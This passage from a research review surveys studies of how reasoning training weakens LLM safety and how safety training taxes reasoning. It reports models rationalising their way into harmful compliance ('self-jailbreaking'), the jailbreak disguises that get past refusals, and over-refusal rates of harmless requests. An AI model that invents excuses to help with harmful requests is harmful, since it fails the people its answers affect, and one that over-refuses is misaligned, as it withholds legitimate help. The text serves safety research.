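Nearly all of these disguised prompts contain a request that would be plainly harmful without the story or cipher. The timetable request is made openly, and its harm appears only when the model connects ordinary details. General reasoning is most likely to help with requests like this, but the jailbreak benchmarks include few of them. The robot-planning tasks come closer, since some involve privacy and social norms. In that study, privacy and social-norm dangers made up 15.7% of the tasks on which every model avoided danger and 42.5% of those on which every model failed to, even though the plans for these dangers were shorter on average than those for physical dangers.

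## What reasoning training and safety training do to each other

Researchers can test premise 3 directly by training a model on mathematics or code, with no safety examples, and comparing its responses to harmful requests before and after. Most who have tried this found that the model became less safe. Safety training can reverse this, but sometimes it also removes much of the new reasoning ability.

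### The safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured both effects on successive versions of one model. They started with an instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made by supervised fine-tuning of the Qwen model on about 1,000 problems with long worked solutions. They then fine-tuned s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses.

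One run used DirectRefusal, a dataset created for the study, in which every chain of thought is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The other used 1,000 examples from SafeChain, whose chains of thought discuss each request at length. Each run took less than 15 minutes on eight graphics cards.

The harmful score in the table is the share of 1,000 test questions for which a moderation model classed the answer as harmful. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition math problems.

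| Model | Harmful score | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned Qwen | 16.7% | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1) | 60.4% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% |
| s1.1 after DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% |
| s1.1 after SafeChain | 30.8% | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% |

Reasoning training raised the average reasoning score by almost 23 points and more than tripled the harmful score, the opposite of what premise 3 predicts. DirectRefusal then removed nearly all the harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. SafeChain reduced accuracy far less, but the harmful score stayed nearly twice as high as the original model's. Huang and colleagues call the lost accuracy a safety tax.

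The loss after DirectRefusal is far too large to be due to chance, but its cause is uncertain. Every training example had the model stop after one sentence, and none showed it solving a problem. The model may have learned to keep all its reasoning short, or to refuse some of the mathematics. Huang and colleagues did not test for over-refusal. When In and colleagues left harmless examples out of their training set, their models refused about 84% of harmless prompts, so part of the loss may come from training only on harmful requests.

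The harmful score also has a weakness, because some of the answers counted in the 60.4% are rude rather than dangerous. One question asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word, and the moderation model classed s1.1's correct answer as hate speech and offensive language. It gave the same labels to the SafeChain version's answer, which wrongly denied that Spanish has such a word beginning with the same letter. But the same moderation model graded all four models, so the rise still reflects a real change in what the model will answer.

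Huang and colleagues repeated the tests on two more reasoning models of the same size, with GPQA as the only measure of reasoning.

| Model | Harmful score: before / DirectRefusal / SafeChain | GPQA: before / DirectRefusal / SafeChain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Qwen-32B | 50.7% / 6.3% / 42.1% | 55.6% / 40.4% / 54.6% |
| LIMO-32B | 29.5% / 1.2% / 30.5% | 49.5% / 34.9% / 41.4% |

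Training on SafeChain lowered LIMO's accuracy by eight points without making it any safer. The DeepSeek model lost only one point, perhaps because a DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples. Among the three reasoning models, those with higher GPQA scores also had higher harmful scores. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the two rise together, but three models are too few to show that. The paper also describes all three as descendants of the same instruction-tuned Qwen, which is doubtful for the DeepSeek model, because DeepSeek usually distilled R1 into pre-trained models that had no safety training to lose.

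### Excuses in the chain of thought

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) examines what models write to find out why training in mathematics would make a model more willing to help with a crime. When asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model noted the problem, then assumed that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences, and answered. Nothing in the prompt suggested this. A model asked for a neighbour's timetable might similarly write that this could be stalking, assume that the user is planning a surprise party, and list the neighbour's free evenings.

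Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model supplies false context that an attacker would otherwise have to invent. They tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on plain StrongREJECT prompts. Before reasoning training, the models complied less than 5% of the time, and afterward they complied 60% to 95% of the time. An answer counted as harmful if it contained even one useful detail, which is a low threshold. Depending on the model, 20% to 60% of the harmful answers involved at least one excuse of this kind, so self-jailbreaking leaves many of them unexplained.

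The models could still recognise harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, they correctly described the request as harmful or illegal in their chain of thought, and when asked directly, they labelled 95% to 99% of the prompts unsafe. They also did not copy their excuses from the training data. Typical phrases such as "maybe the user" do not occur in s1.1's training data.

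To test whether the excuses have any effect, Yong and Bach located two patterns in the network's activity, one that tracks compliance and one that tracks how harmful the model perceives the request to be. In 102 cases, they stopped the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 at an excuse and had it rewrite that sentence until the excuse was gone. The excuses raised the compliance measure by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harm by 2.9, while the replacement sentences changed each by 0.2 or less. Artificially strengthening the perceived-harm pattern just after an excuse brought refusals back.

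This is good evidence that the excuses matter, but the model was already inclined to comply before it wrote any. At the last token of a harmful prompt, s1.1 leaned strongly towards compliance, while the original Qwen leaned strongly against it. A version of s1.1 trained on some safety examples along with the reasoning problems still made excuses in about 37% of its safe responses, but refused anyway. Excuses therefore seem to lead to compliance mainly when a model has already shifted towards it. How mathematics training causes that shift remains unclear.

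### The first word

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, trace the shift to when the model starts writing. They compared distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with instruction-tuned models from the same families. They extracted internal directions associated with refusal from each instruction-tuned model, then measured how strongly both models' activations aligned with those directions at each token.

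The instruction-tuned model and the reasoning model looked fairly similar while reading a harmful prompt, but at the first token of the response, the refusal signal stayed strong in the instruction-tuned model and fell sharply in the reasoning model. Reasoning models nearly always open with "Okay" or "Alright", and Yang and colleagues found that the last layers make these words so likely that words like "Sorry" have almost no chance.

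They tested the idea by intervening at the first token, and found that a change there can alter the whole response. Forcing that token to be "Safety" cut the share of StrongREJECT prompts that drew harmful answers from 37.4% to 4.5% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama version and from 49.2% to 20.1% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version. Strengthening the refusal signal at that token worked about as well, cutting the share to 7.4% for Llama and 15% for Qwen.

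It's less certain that the drop in the signal makes these models unsafe. They open with "Okay" even when they go on to refuse, and in the Llama version the signal also drops on harmless prompts. A larger drop also doesn't always go with more harmful answers. On Yang and colleagues' normalised measure, the gap between the reasoning model and the instruction-tuned model widened by 189% at the first token for Llama and by only 20% for the smaller Qwen, yet that Qwen version gave more harmful answers than the Llama version.

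Yang and colleagues' remedy, SafeToken, is a single artificial token inserted just before the response. They train only the token's internal representation, using 1,000 safety examples, and leave the rest of the model fixed. Harmful answers fell to 2.2% and 4.8%, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 5.2% to 11.6% for Llama and from 13.2% to 37.2% for Qwen. WildJailbreak prompts still succeeded 23% to 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that the disguise in these prompts misleads the model about the harm while it is still reading, so a token placed after the prompt comes too late.

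### Opposing directions inside the network

Reasoning and safety may also interfere with each other inside the network. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. Afterwards, the 3-billion-parameter model fulfilled 20.3% of 300 harmful prompts, up from 10%, and the 7-billion-parameter model fulfilled 25.3%, up from 13.3%.

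At each layer, they computed a safety direction from the difference between refusals and compliant answers to the same prompts, and a reasoning direction from the difference between correct and incorrect solutions. In the middle and later layers, the two directions were slightly opposed, with a cosine similarity averaging about −0.13, where −1 would mean exact opposition. On this account, training that moves the model along the reasoning direction also moves it slightly away from refusing.

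The reasoning direction may partly reflect who wrote the text as well as reasoning, because the correct solutions were reference answers and the incorrect ones were the model's own attempts. The training also barely improved reasoning. GPQA accuracy fell by one point in the smaller model and rose by two in the larger, and most AIME changes were within the variation between runs.

Another of their tests closely matches the self-jailbreaking results. After training, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal activity could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with about 98% accuracy. A second classifier, which used the same activity to predict whether the model would refuse, became no better than always guessing the more common outcome. The model had kept its safety knowledge, but that knowledge no longer affected its responses in the same way.

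Zhu and colleagues then added a penalty to the reasoning training:

loss = ordinary training loss + γ × average over selected layers of (shift along the safety direction)²

The shift is how far the layer's activity has moved along the safety direction from that of the original model, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty for a shift of 2 is four times the penalty for a shift of 1. Movement at right angles to the safety direction isn't penalized, so the network should be free to learn in those directions.

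With the penalty, harmfulness returned to about its original level, 10% in the smaller model and 11.3% in the larger. GPQA accuracy ended 3.8 points below the original in the smaller model and 2 points below in the larger. Penalising seven layers of the smaller model had no effect on safety because later layers shifted instead, so Zhu and colleagues had to extend the penalty to 14 layers. The larger model did become safer, but mostly because it less often wrote the long chains of thought that the training was supposed to teach.

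### Longer chains and attention to the request

*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) kept the model fixed and varied how long it could reason, whereas the three accounts above concern what training changes. Qwen3-8B refused more than 99% of plain harmful requests whether reasoning was on or off. When requests were disguised, reasoning lowered its refusal rate from 85.6% to 73.1% for persuasive rewrites, and from 92.3% to 57.4% and from 46.4% to 40% for two other kinds of disguise.

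They call the effect alignment collapse and attribute it to diluted attention. When a model computes its next token, it divides a fixed amount of attention among all the earlier tokens:

share of attention on the request = P / (P + R)

P is the total attention weight on the request's tokens, and R is the total on the reasoning so far. If every token had equal weight, a 200-token request would receive all of the attention at first and only a tenth after 1,800 tokens of reasoning. Wu and colleagues measured attention in the model and found that the request's share did fall as the reasoning grew longer.

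To test whether dilution causes the harm, they repeated the request after the chain of thought, just before the answer. For the disguise where reasoning had lowered refusals most, refusals rose from 57.4% to 64.6%, recovering about a fifth of the drop. They recovered fully for the third disguise and hardly at all for persuasive rewrites. Dilution therefore probably explains part of the harm, but only a small part in the worst case. Repeating the request might also help simply because it prompts the model to judge the request again.

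Much of the paper's other evidence has little to do with safety. Wu and colleagues added irrelevant text to mathematics problems and measured how much accuracy fell. With Qwen3-14B, wrapping a problem in a family story lowered accuracy from 31.7% to 28.8% without reasoning, and from 49.2% to 32.9% with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. The loss grew with the length of the reasoning, but accuracy on the altered problems was still higher with reasoning than without.

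The refusal results seem to contradict Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI, who found that more reasoning often made o1 harder to attack. But the two groups used different attacks, and OpenAI had trained o1 to apply safety policies in its chain of thought. As in the *RAPO* experiments, the content of a long chain of thought may matter more than its length.

### Where the loss does not appear

Zhu and colleagues did not find the same loss of safety in either of two runs with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, in similar-sized models from Google (Gemma 3) and the French company Mistral (Ministral 3), or in the smallest Qwen when they trained it on short step-by-step mathematics solutions instead. These results count against any claim that reasoning training must weaken safety.

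Zhu and colleagues counted a case only if safety fell while reasoning held steady or improved. The short solutions did not preserve the Qwen model's reasoning, so that run was excluded regardless of its safety results. Gemma's safety results were mixed, and its mathematics got worse. Ministral is the clearest exception on safety because it did not fulfil more harmful requests, but its reasoning got much worse. None of these three runs produced a model that reasoned better and stayed safe.

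The type of reasoning training may also matter. s1.1, the distilled DeepSeek models and the Qwen models that Zhu and colleagues trained all learned by imitating written chains of thought. Imitation can teach a model habits, such as opening with "Okay" and going straight to the solution, along with mathematics. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model learns from its own attempts, and developers often add a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. This may disturb earlier safety training less.

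Two of the nine models in the self-jailbreaking study bear on whether reinforcement learning damages safety less than imitation does, and neither is encouraging. Nvidia's Nemotron model had its final training by reinforcement learning, but it started from a distilled DeepSeek model that imitation had already changed, so the effects of the two methods can't be separated. UniReason, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, learned from 47,000 mathematics problems by reinforcement learning alone, and it also self-jailbroke and complied with most harmful requests. This shows that reinforcement learning does not guarantee safety, but not that it is as damaging as imitation. Testing that would require applying both methods to the same safety-trained model with the same problems.

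The full DeepSeek-R1 had extensive reasoning training, yet it refused 99.6% of plain harmful requests in Wu and colleagues' tests. After the reasoning training, its developers added a stage of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, which the smaller distilled models did not receive. One model can evidently both reason at length and refuse openly harmful requests, although some ways of disguising such requests still got past R1's refusals easily.

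### How much safety training costs

How much safety training reduces reasoning ability depends heavily on the safety data. STAR-1 is a set of 1,000 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 reasons about harmful requests from written safety policies. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) compared STAR-1 with SafeChain on two reasoning models, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion parameters and Qwen3-8B. They also trained both models by reinforcement learning on the STAR-1 prompts. The table gives the DeepSeek model's result first. AIR-Bench covers 314 types of risk taken from regulations and company policies, and its score is the share of prompts refused.

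| Training | AIR-Bench | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% / 40% | 49.2% / 59.5% | 46.3% / 74.2% |
| Imitating SafeChain | 25% / 29% | 48.5% / 57.0% | 42.6% / 67.6% |
| Imitating STAR-1 | 59% / 51% | 47.5% / 59.8% | 46.9% / 74.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 66% / 58% | 49.7% / 58.3% | 49.5% / 75.2% |

Jia and colleagues present this as a case for reinforcement learning over imitation, and reinforcement learning did make both models safer than imitation did, with almost no loss in reasoning. But the choice of dataset made a much bigger difference than the choice of method. Imitation training on STAR-1 lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 1.7 points and didn't lower Qwen3's, so there was hardly any reasoning loss left for reinforcement learning to prevent.

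Training on SafeChain made Qwen3 less safe. Yang and colleagues found the same with different tests, in which harmful answers to StrongREJECT prompts rose from 5.8% to 38.3% after the training. Qwen3 already refuses most plain harmful requests, and the SafeChain examples come from a DeepSeek model that refuses fewer. Training on that model's answers may have made Qwen3 behave more like it, even though the examples were supposed to be safe.

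In tests by Yang and colleagues, STAR-1 nearly eliminated harmful answers to plain requests, but it also made models refuse more harmless requests, which the reasoning scores don't measure. Qwen3-8B's over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 1.6% to 44.8%, and the rates for the distilled DeepSeek models rose from 5.2% to 25.2% and from 13.2% to 41.6%. Jia and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so some of the rise in their AIR-Bench scores, including the rise from reinforcement learning, could come from models refusing more in general.

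The two groups disagree about whether STAR-1 hurts reasoning. Jia and colleagues found that it raised Qwen3-8B's GPQA score by 0.3 points, while Yang and colleagues found that it lowered the score by 10.6. For the untrained model, they report MATH-500 scores of 96.4% and 79.6%, respectively. Since both tested the same model, their test settings must have differed, and that 17-point gap is larger than nearly every drop in reasoning scores these studies report after safety training. AIME results based on a single run call for particular caution. SafeToken only inserted one token in the 8-billion-parameter Llama version, yet the model solved four fewer of the 30 problems in AIME 2024.

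Jia and colleagues also suggest why imitation might damage reasoning. They measured entropy at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Entropy is high when a model spreads probability over several possible next tokens and near 0 when it puts almost all of it on one. On mathematics problems, average entropy was 3.12 in the original DeepSeek model, 3.00 after reinforcement learning and 2.73 after imitating STAR-1. They conclude that imitation makes the model explore fewer approaches. But the model that imitated STAR-1 did slightly better than the original on these problems, so the reduced exploration did no visible harm here.

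Imitation also transfers poorly between model families. On another safety benchmark, scored from 0 to 1, STAR-1 improved the DeepSeek model by 0.39 and IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02. Granite started from a higher score, but the DeepSeek model still overtook it. Jia and colleagues found that the STAR-1 text was much more probable under the DeepSeek model than under Granite, as expected, since DeepSeek-R1 wrote it. Their version of reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model trains on its own responses. However, the reward comes from a second model trained to predict preferences, so it can reflect that model's mistakes, unlike a reward based on automatically checking a mathematics answer.

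### Which training should come first

A model trained first for safety and then for reasoning may lose its safety, as s1.1 did. Safety training after reasoning training can restore it, as *ThinkSafe* also sets out to do, but may weaken the model's reasoning, a loss known as the safety tax. Developers can also mix safety and reasoning examples in a single stage.

Yong and Bach repeated s1.1's training of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 problems, this time adding some safety examples from STAR-1. Fifty of these examples were enough to keep the model refusing harmful requests. They ran the same experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

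| Share of prompts that drew harmful answers | Qwen, reasoning only | Qwen, with 50 safety examples | Llama, reasoning only | Llama, with 50 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 80.2% | 4.9% | 81.7% | 8.1% |
| StrongREJECT, reworded in the past tense | 88.6% | 16.8% | 89.4% | 17.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 19.7% | 94.1% | 24.6% |

The Qwen model's scores on GPQA and MATH-500 did not fall. With all 1,000 STAR-1 examples, Llama's rates were 7.8% on StrongREJECT and 21.4% on WildJailbreak, so twenty times as much safety data brought little further improvement. STAR-1's requests are plainly worded, so Yong and Bach infer that models need training examples with disguised requests to learn to resist them.

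Surprisingly few safety examples preserved the model's refusals, which training on 1,000 mathematics problems would otherwise have destroyed. The model probably already knew how to refuse and needed only a few examples of refusing within a long chain of thought. That would also explain why In and colleagues could make distilled models much safer with about 1,000 short examples without lowering their mathematics scores. But Yong and Bach did not test for over-refusal in their main evaluation. That test would be the most useful addition, because training on STAR-1 increased over-refusal in other models.

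Mixing looks like the best of the three orders on this evidence, but nobody has compared them properly. The results so far come from different models, data and amounts of training. A fair comparison would train copies of one instruction-tuned model on the same reasoning and safety examples, one copy per order, and measure each copy's harmful compliance, over-refusal and reasoning.

Half of the prompts in *STAIR*'s warm-up are harmful, so the warm-up mixes safety with reasoning rather than putting reasoning first. A developer who took "reason first" to mean training at length on mathematics and leaving safety for later would be following a different method, and the experiments with s1.1 show what can happen to the model before the safety training.

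### Correcting the safety update

Even when safety and reasoning examples are mixed in one training stage, they can push the same parameters in opposite directions. *SAVeR²* deals with this within each training step. After a short warm-up, it trains on safety prompts together with mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, and computes one gradient for the safety prompts and another for the reasoning tasks. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters would most improve a score.

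Write gₛ for the safety gradient and gᵣ for the reasoning gradient. Their inner product, gₛ·gᵣ, is the sum of the products of matching entries. If it is negative, a step that improves safety makes reasoning worse. *SAVeR²* then replaces the safety gradient with the closest direction that does not have this effect:

corrected gₛ = gₛ − [min(0, gₛ·gᵣ) / ‖gᵣ‖²] × gᵣ

Here ‖gᵣ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of gᵣ. For example, if a model has two parameters, a safety gradient of (2, −1) and a reasoning gradient of (0, 1), the inner product is 2 × 0 + (−1) × 1 = −1, so the gradients conflict. Since ‖gᵣ‖² is 1, the corrected gradient is (2, −1) + (0, 1) = (2, 0). The method keeps the change to the first parameter, which doesn't affect reasoning, and drops the change to the second, which would have made reasoning worse. If the inner product is zero or positive, the minimum in the formula is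 0 and the safety gradient is unchanged. Training then updates the model along the corrected safety gradient plus a weighted copy of the reasoning gradient.

The protection is only to first order because a gradient gives the slope at the current point, and the slope can change along the step. Suppose the reasoning score is y − x², where x and y are the two parameters and both start at 0. The reasoning gradient at that point is (0, 1), as in the example. A step one tenth as long as the uncorrected safety gradient leads to x = 0.2 and y = −0.1, which lowers the reasoning score by 0.14. The corrected step leaves y at 0 but still moves x to 0.2, so the score falls by 0.04. With steps ten times smaller, the score falls by about 0.01 without the correction and 0.0004 with it. Taking small steps and recomputing the gradients keeps the remaining drop small, but these drops could still add up to a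 noticeable one over thousands of steps.

When the gradients conflict strongly, the correction can remove most of the safety signal. A safety gradient of (0.2, −1) would become (0.2, 0), so the model would learn very little about safety from that step. *SAVeR²* therefore scores each reasoning example by how much it conflicts with the safety gradient and keeps those that conflict least. This preserves more of the safety update, but it discards the examples that the update would harm most, so the correction protects the reasoning that was least at risk.

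Sun and colleagues report that the full method gave better safety and less over-refusal than earlier methods on models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, without compromising general reasoning. If that holds up, it is the best evidence so far that large models can avoid the safety tax. The result alone does not show that the projection preserved the models' reasoning, because the method also rewards correct answers to mathematics and coding problems throughout safety training, which might have been enough.

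## How models generate their own safety reasoning data

GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 wrote most of the safety reasoning in the training sets described so far. According to premise 4, a model that has learned to reason can write this data itself and improve by training on it. The idea comes from work on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where a program can check every answer.

### A loop that depends on an answer key

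Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained GPT-J, a pre-trained model with 6 billion parameters, on its own reasoning. Their loop has five steps:

1. Show the model about ten questions with worked reasoning, then have it write reasoning and an answer for thousands of new questions.
2. Keep the reasoning that ends in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, give it the correct answer as a hint and have it write reasoning that leads there. Delete the hint before training.
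4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept.
5. Use the fine-tuned model to write the next round of reasoning, and repeat until accuracy stops rising.

Without the hints, the model would never train on questions it could not already solve, so it would eventually stop improving. Starting from the original model each time limits overfitting. Zelikman and colleagues note that keeping only correct attempts is a rough form of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

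GPT-J reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. It scored 60% when fine-tuned to answer without reasoning, and a fine-tuned model 30 times larger scored 73%. On addition, GPT-J at first got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, even with worked examples in the prompt. After 16 rounds of training, it averaged 89.5% on sums of up to five digits.

Nobody checks the reasoning in this loop. The method assumes that reasoning which reaches the right answer is usually good, but this assumption is less reliable when the answer is easier to guess. Suppose half of a model's reasoning chains are sound and always reach the right answer, while the other half are unsound and reach it only by luck. If a lucky guess is right one time in a thousand, as it might be for a numerical answer, about one in a thousand of the chains kept is unsound. With five answer options,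 one in six is unsound, and with two options, one in three. Zelikman and colleagues warn that yes-or-no decisions produce many poor chains for this reason.

Safety is close to a yes-or-no decision, so a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. It might refuse a request for a neighbour's timetable because it has noticed the risk of stalking, or because it has confused calendars with medical records, and a filter that checks only for refusals keeps both chains of reasoning. The answer key is also harder to write than for arithmetic, because somebody has to recognise a disguised request as harmful before they can mark a refusal as correct. Some responses, such as a refusal that offers a useful alternative, fall between right and wrong. Safety methods therefore replace the answer key with a judge, and they differ mainly in which judge they use and how much help the model gets while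 it writes.

### Searching for better steps

In *STAIR*, the model judges itself. After the warm-up, Zhang and colleagues have it explore many ways of reasoning about each prompt with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play board games. The prompt is the root of a tree, each reasoning step is a branch, and every path ends in a final answer. The search repeats four operations:

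- **Selection** follows the most promising branches down from the prompt.
- **Expansion** has the model write four alternative next steps.
- **Rollout** picks one of these steps and has the model continue from it to a final answer.
- **Backpropagation** scores that answer and updates the value of every step on the path to it.

"Most promising" does not simply mean the highest value so far, because a good step may have had one unlucky rollout. The search chooses the branch with the highest

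value + 1.5 × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of visits to the branch and N is the number of visits to its parent. Suppose the search has visited the parent 20 times. A branch with a value of 1.5 after 12 visits gets 2.25, and one with a value of 0.5 after only two visits gets 2.34, so the search tries the neglected branch next. The budget is 200 repetitions per prompt. With about 10,000 prompts in a round, that comes to roughly two million answers, which the model must both write and rate.

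The finished tree supplies pairs of better and worse steps. Both steps in a pair follow the same earlier reasoning, and their values differ by more than a set threshold. The better step's value must also exceed a second threshold, so that the model does not learn to prefer the less bad of two bad steps. In the timetable example, the model might sort the neighbour's posts by weekday in one step and, in the other, question why anyone would want to know which evenings she is alone. If most answers that follow the first step are timetables and most that follow the second are refusals, the second step gets a much higher value, although nobody has graded the step itself.

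Training then applies DPO to each pair:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(new probability of better step / old) − log(new probability of worse step / old)])

The old probabilities come from the model at the start of the round, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a fixed setting. The new model then runs the search on the next round's prompts.

### A reward that puts safety first

The score for each final answer combines its safety S and its helpfulness H, both between −1 and 1, where a positive S means that the answer is safe:

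R = S·H + 2S = S × (H + 2)

Zhang and colleagues wanted this reward to have three properties, all of which follow from the second form. First, every safe answer should score higher than every unsafe one. Since H is at least −1, H + 2 is always positive, so R is positive for a safe answer and negative for an unsafe one. Second, greater helpfulness should raise the reward for a safe answer and lower it for an unsafe one. Raising H changes R by S times the increase, so R rises if S is positive and falls if S is negative.

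Third, the reward should reduce to a single aim when only one matters. If every answer has S = 1, as on a harmless prompt, R is H + 2, so the differences between answers are the same as for helpfulness alone, and the search works as it would without the safety term. If every answer has H = −1, R equals S.

Constants other than 2 would also work. If the reward is S × (H + k), the first property requires H + k to stay positive, so k must be greater than 1. The third requires H + k to equal 1 for some possible value of H, so k can be at most 2. Zhang and colleagues use this maximum.

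The following table shows the formula's results for four responses to the timetable request, alongside the sum of the two scores. The ratings are made up.

| Response | H | S | H + S | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detailed, accurate timetable | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.1 | −2.32 |
| A vague timetable of little use | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.3 | −1.20 |
| A bare refusal | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.35 |
| A refusal that offers to help write the neighbour a note | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.16 |

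A simple sum ranks the vague timetable last, whereas R ranks the detailed one last, which would help a stalker most. A sum can even rank a harmful response above a refusal. If the detailed timetable had an S of −0.2, its sum would be 0.7, higher than the bare refusal's 0.4, but its R would be −0.58.

In practice, the ratings are coarser. The model labels each answer safe or unsafe and rates its helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the method rescales both to between −1 and 1. If S is either −1 or 1, safe answers score between 1 and 3 and unsafe ones between −3 and −1. The model may rarely write the fourth kind of response, because the warm-up taught it to refuse harmful requests briefly, and the search can only reward what the model writes. The sign of R depends on the model's own label, so a detailed timetable that it wrongly labels safe earns the maximum score of 3.

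### Three rounds of *STAIR*

Zhang and colleagues ran the loop three times, using 5,000 safety prompts and 5,000 general prompts in each round. They included jailbreak prompts only in the second and third rounds. GPT-4o graded the StrongREJECT tests, so the scores in the first two rows do not depend on the model's ratings of its own answers.

| | After warm-up | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
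| Jailbreak prompts used in the round | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Llama, StrongREJECT under jailbreaks (high is good) | 0.654 | 0.696 | 0.797 | 0.880 |
| Qwen, StrongREJECT under jailbreaks (high is good) | 0.736 | 0.761 | 0.814 | 0.849 |
| Llama, toxic prompts from real conversations refused | 50.7% | 58.0% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| Llama, GSM8K | 86.1% | 86.8% | 87.3% | 87.6% |
| Llama, wins against GPT-4 on general requests | 31.2% | 34.5% | 36.2% | 38.7% |
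| Llama, test of privacy judgement | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Both models became safer in every round, and Llama also became slightly better at mathematics and general requests. But both models' resistance to jailbreaks rose fastest once the training included jailbreak prompts. The first round had none and raised jailbreak resistance by only 0.042 for Llama and 0.025 for Qwen, so self-improvement alone does not explain the whole gain.

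A control run helps separate the two causes. When Zhang and colleagues generated data from all the prompts in a single round, Llama reached 0.734, which is 0.038 above the first round's result and 0.146 below the result of three rounds. More and harder prompts can explain the first difference, but spreading the work over several rounds seems to matter more. This could be because a better model writes better data, as Zhang and colleagues believe, or because each round measures change from a fresh starting point, which lets the model move further from where it began. Longer training does not explain the gain, since training three times as long on the first round's data gave only 0.675.

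Llama's privacy score fell, and Qwen's also dropped in the last round, from 0.86 to 0.76. As with SACPO, these drops may mean that the models had begun to refuse harmless privacy questions, but Zhang and colleagues did not test for over-refusal.

They also compared ways to train Llama on the same search trees in the first round. Fine-tuning it to imitate its own best complete responses, as in *STaR*, lowered its score from 0.654 to 0.622. DPO, which also uses the model's worse attempts, raised the score to 0.666 with pairs of complete responses and to 0.696 with pairs of steps.

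Self-generated data also did little for jailbreak resistance when it contained no reasoning. Self-Rewarding runs three rounds of DPO on responses that the model writes and rates itself, without reasoning steps. Llama then refused 99% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, the same as the finished *STAIR* model, but its StrongREJECT score rose only from 0.405 to 0.463. The comparison with *STAIR* isn't exact, because Self-Rewarding had no warm-up on data written by GPT-4o.

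### Rules, flawed openings and hints

Training Llama to imitate its own best responses may have failed because they were too close to what it already wrote. An imitation loop can avoid this by giving the model extra help while it writes and removing that help before training. *STAR-S*, by Wu, Zhao and colleagues (January 2026), takes this approach. They are a different group from the one that studied longer chains and attention to the request. Their method starts with two models that already reason at length, Qwen3-14B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 distilled into a 14-billion-parameter Qwen.

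The first kind of help is a set of rules in the prompt. Five rules concern safety, and one forbids providing private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. That rule covers the neighbour's timetable, since her posts are public. Five general rules call for informative, helpful and balanced answers. Removing the general rules barely changed safety but raised over-refusal from 11.6% to 15.9% for the distilled model and from 14.1% to 18.7% for Qwen3.

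The second is a flawed opening. Wu and colleagues have the original model respond without the rules, cut a piece of random length from its reasoning, and place it at the start of the new response. For the timetable, the piece might read "I'll sort the posts by day and note when she leaves". The model has to continue from there, so it must correct the mistake to respond safely. They train the model only on the continuation, so it does not learn to write the bad opening.

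If the model still fails to refuse a harmful request, it gets a hint that the request is harmful and that its reasoning so far may contain errors. The hint serves the same purpose as the correct answers that Zelikman and colleagues supply after failures. A separate classifier, WildGuard, then checks the responses, and the method keeps only refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. Each round fine-tunes the original model on the new data, with the rules and hints removed, and the fine-tuned model generates the data for the next round.

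Training used 5,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and 1,000 ordinary requests. The table gives the average share of safe responses across six kinds of jailbreak, and the full method's figure is from after two rounds. The classifier that graded these responses was different from the one that filtered the training data.

| | Distilled DeepSeek-R1, 14B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.9% | 20.8% |
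| Original model with the rules in its prompt | 84.4% | 83.8% |
| Fine-tuned on reasoning written with the rules | 81.1% | 87.4% |
| Full method | 93.6% | 95.8% |

Putting the rules in the distilled model's prompt, without any training, accounts for 62.5 of the 71.7 points it gained. In the *SaRO* experiments, by contrast, a prompt with a safety procedure sometimes made instruction-tuned models easier to jailbreak. The models here were larger than those in *SaRO* and already wrote long chains of reasoning, which may be why they could use the rules.

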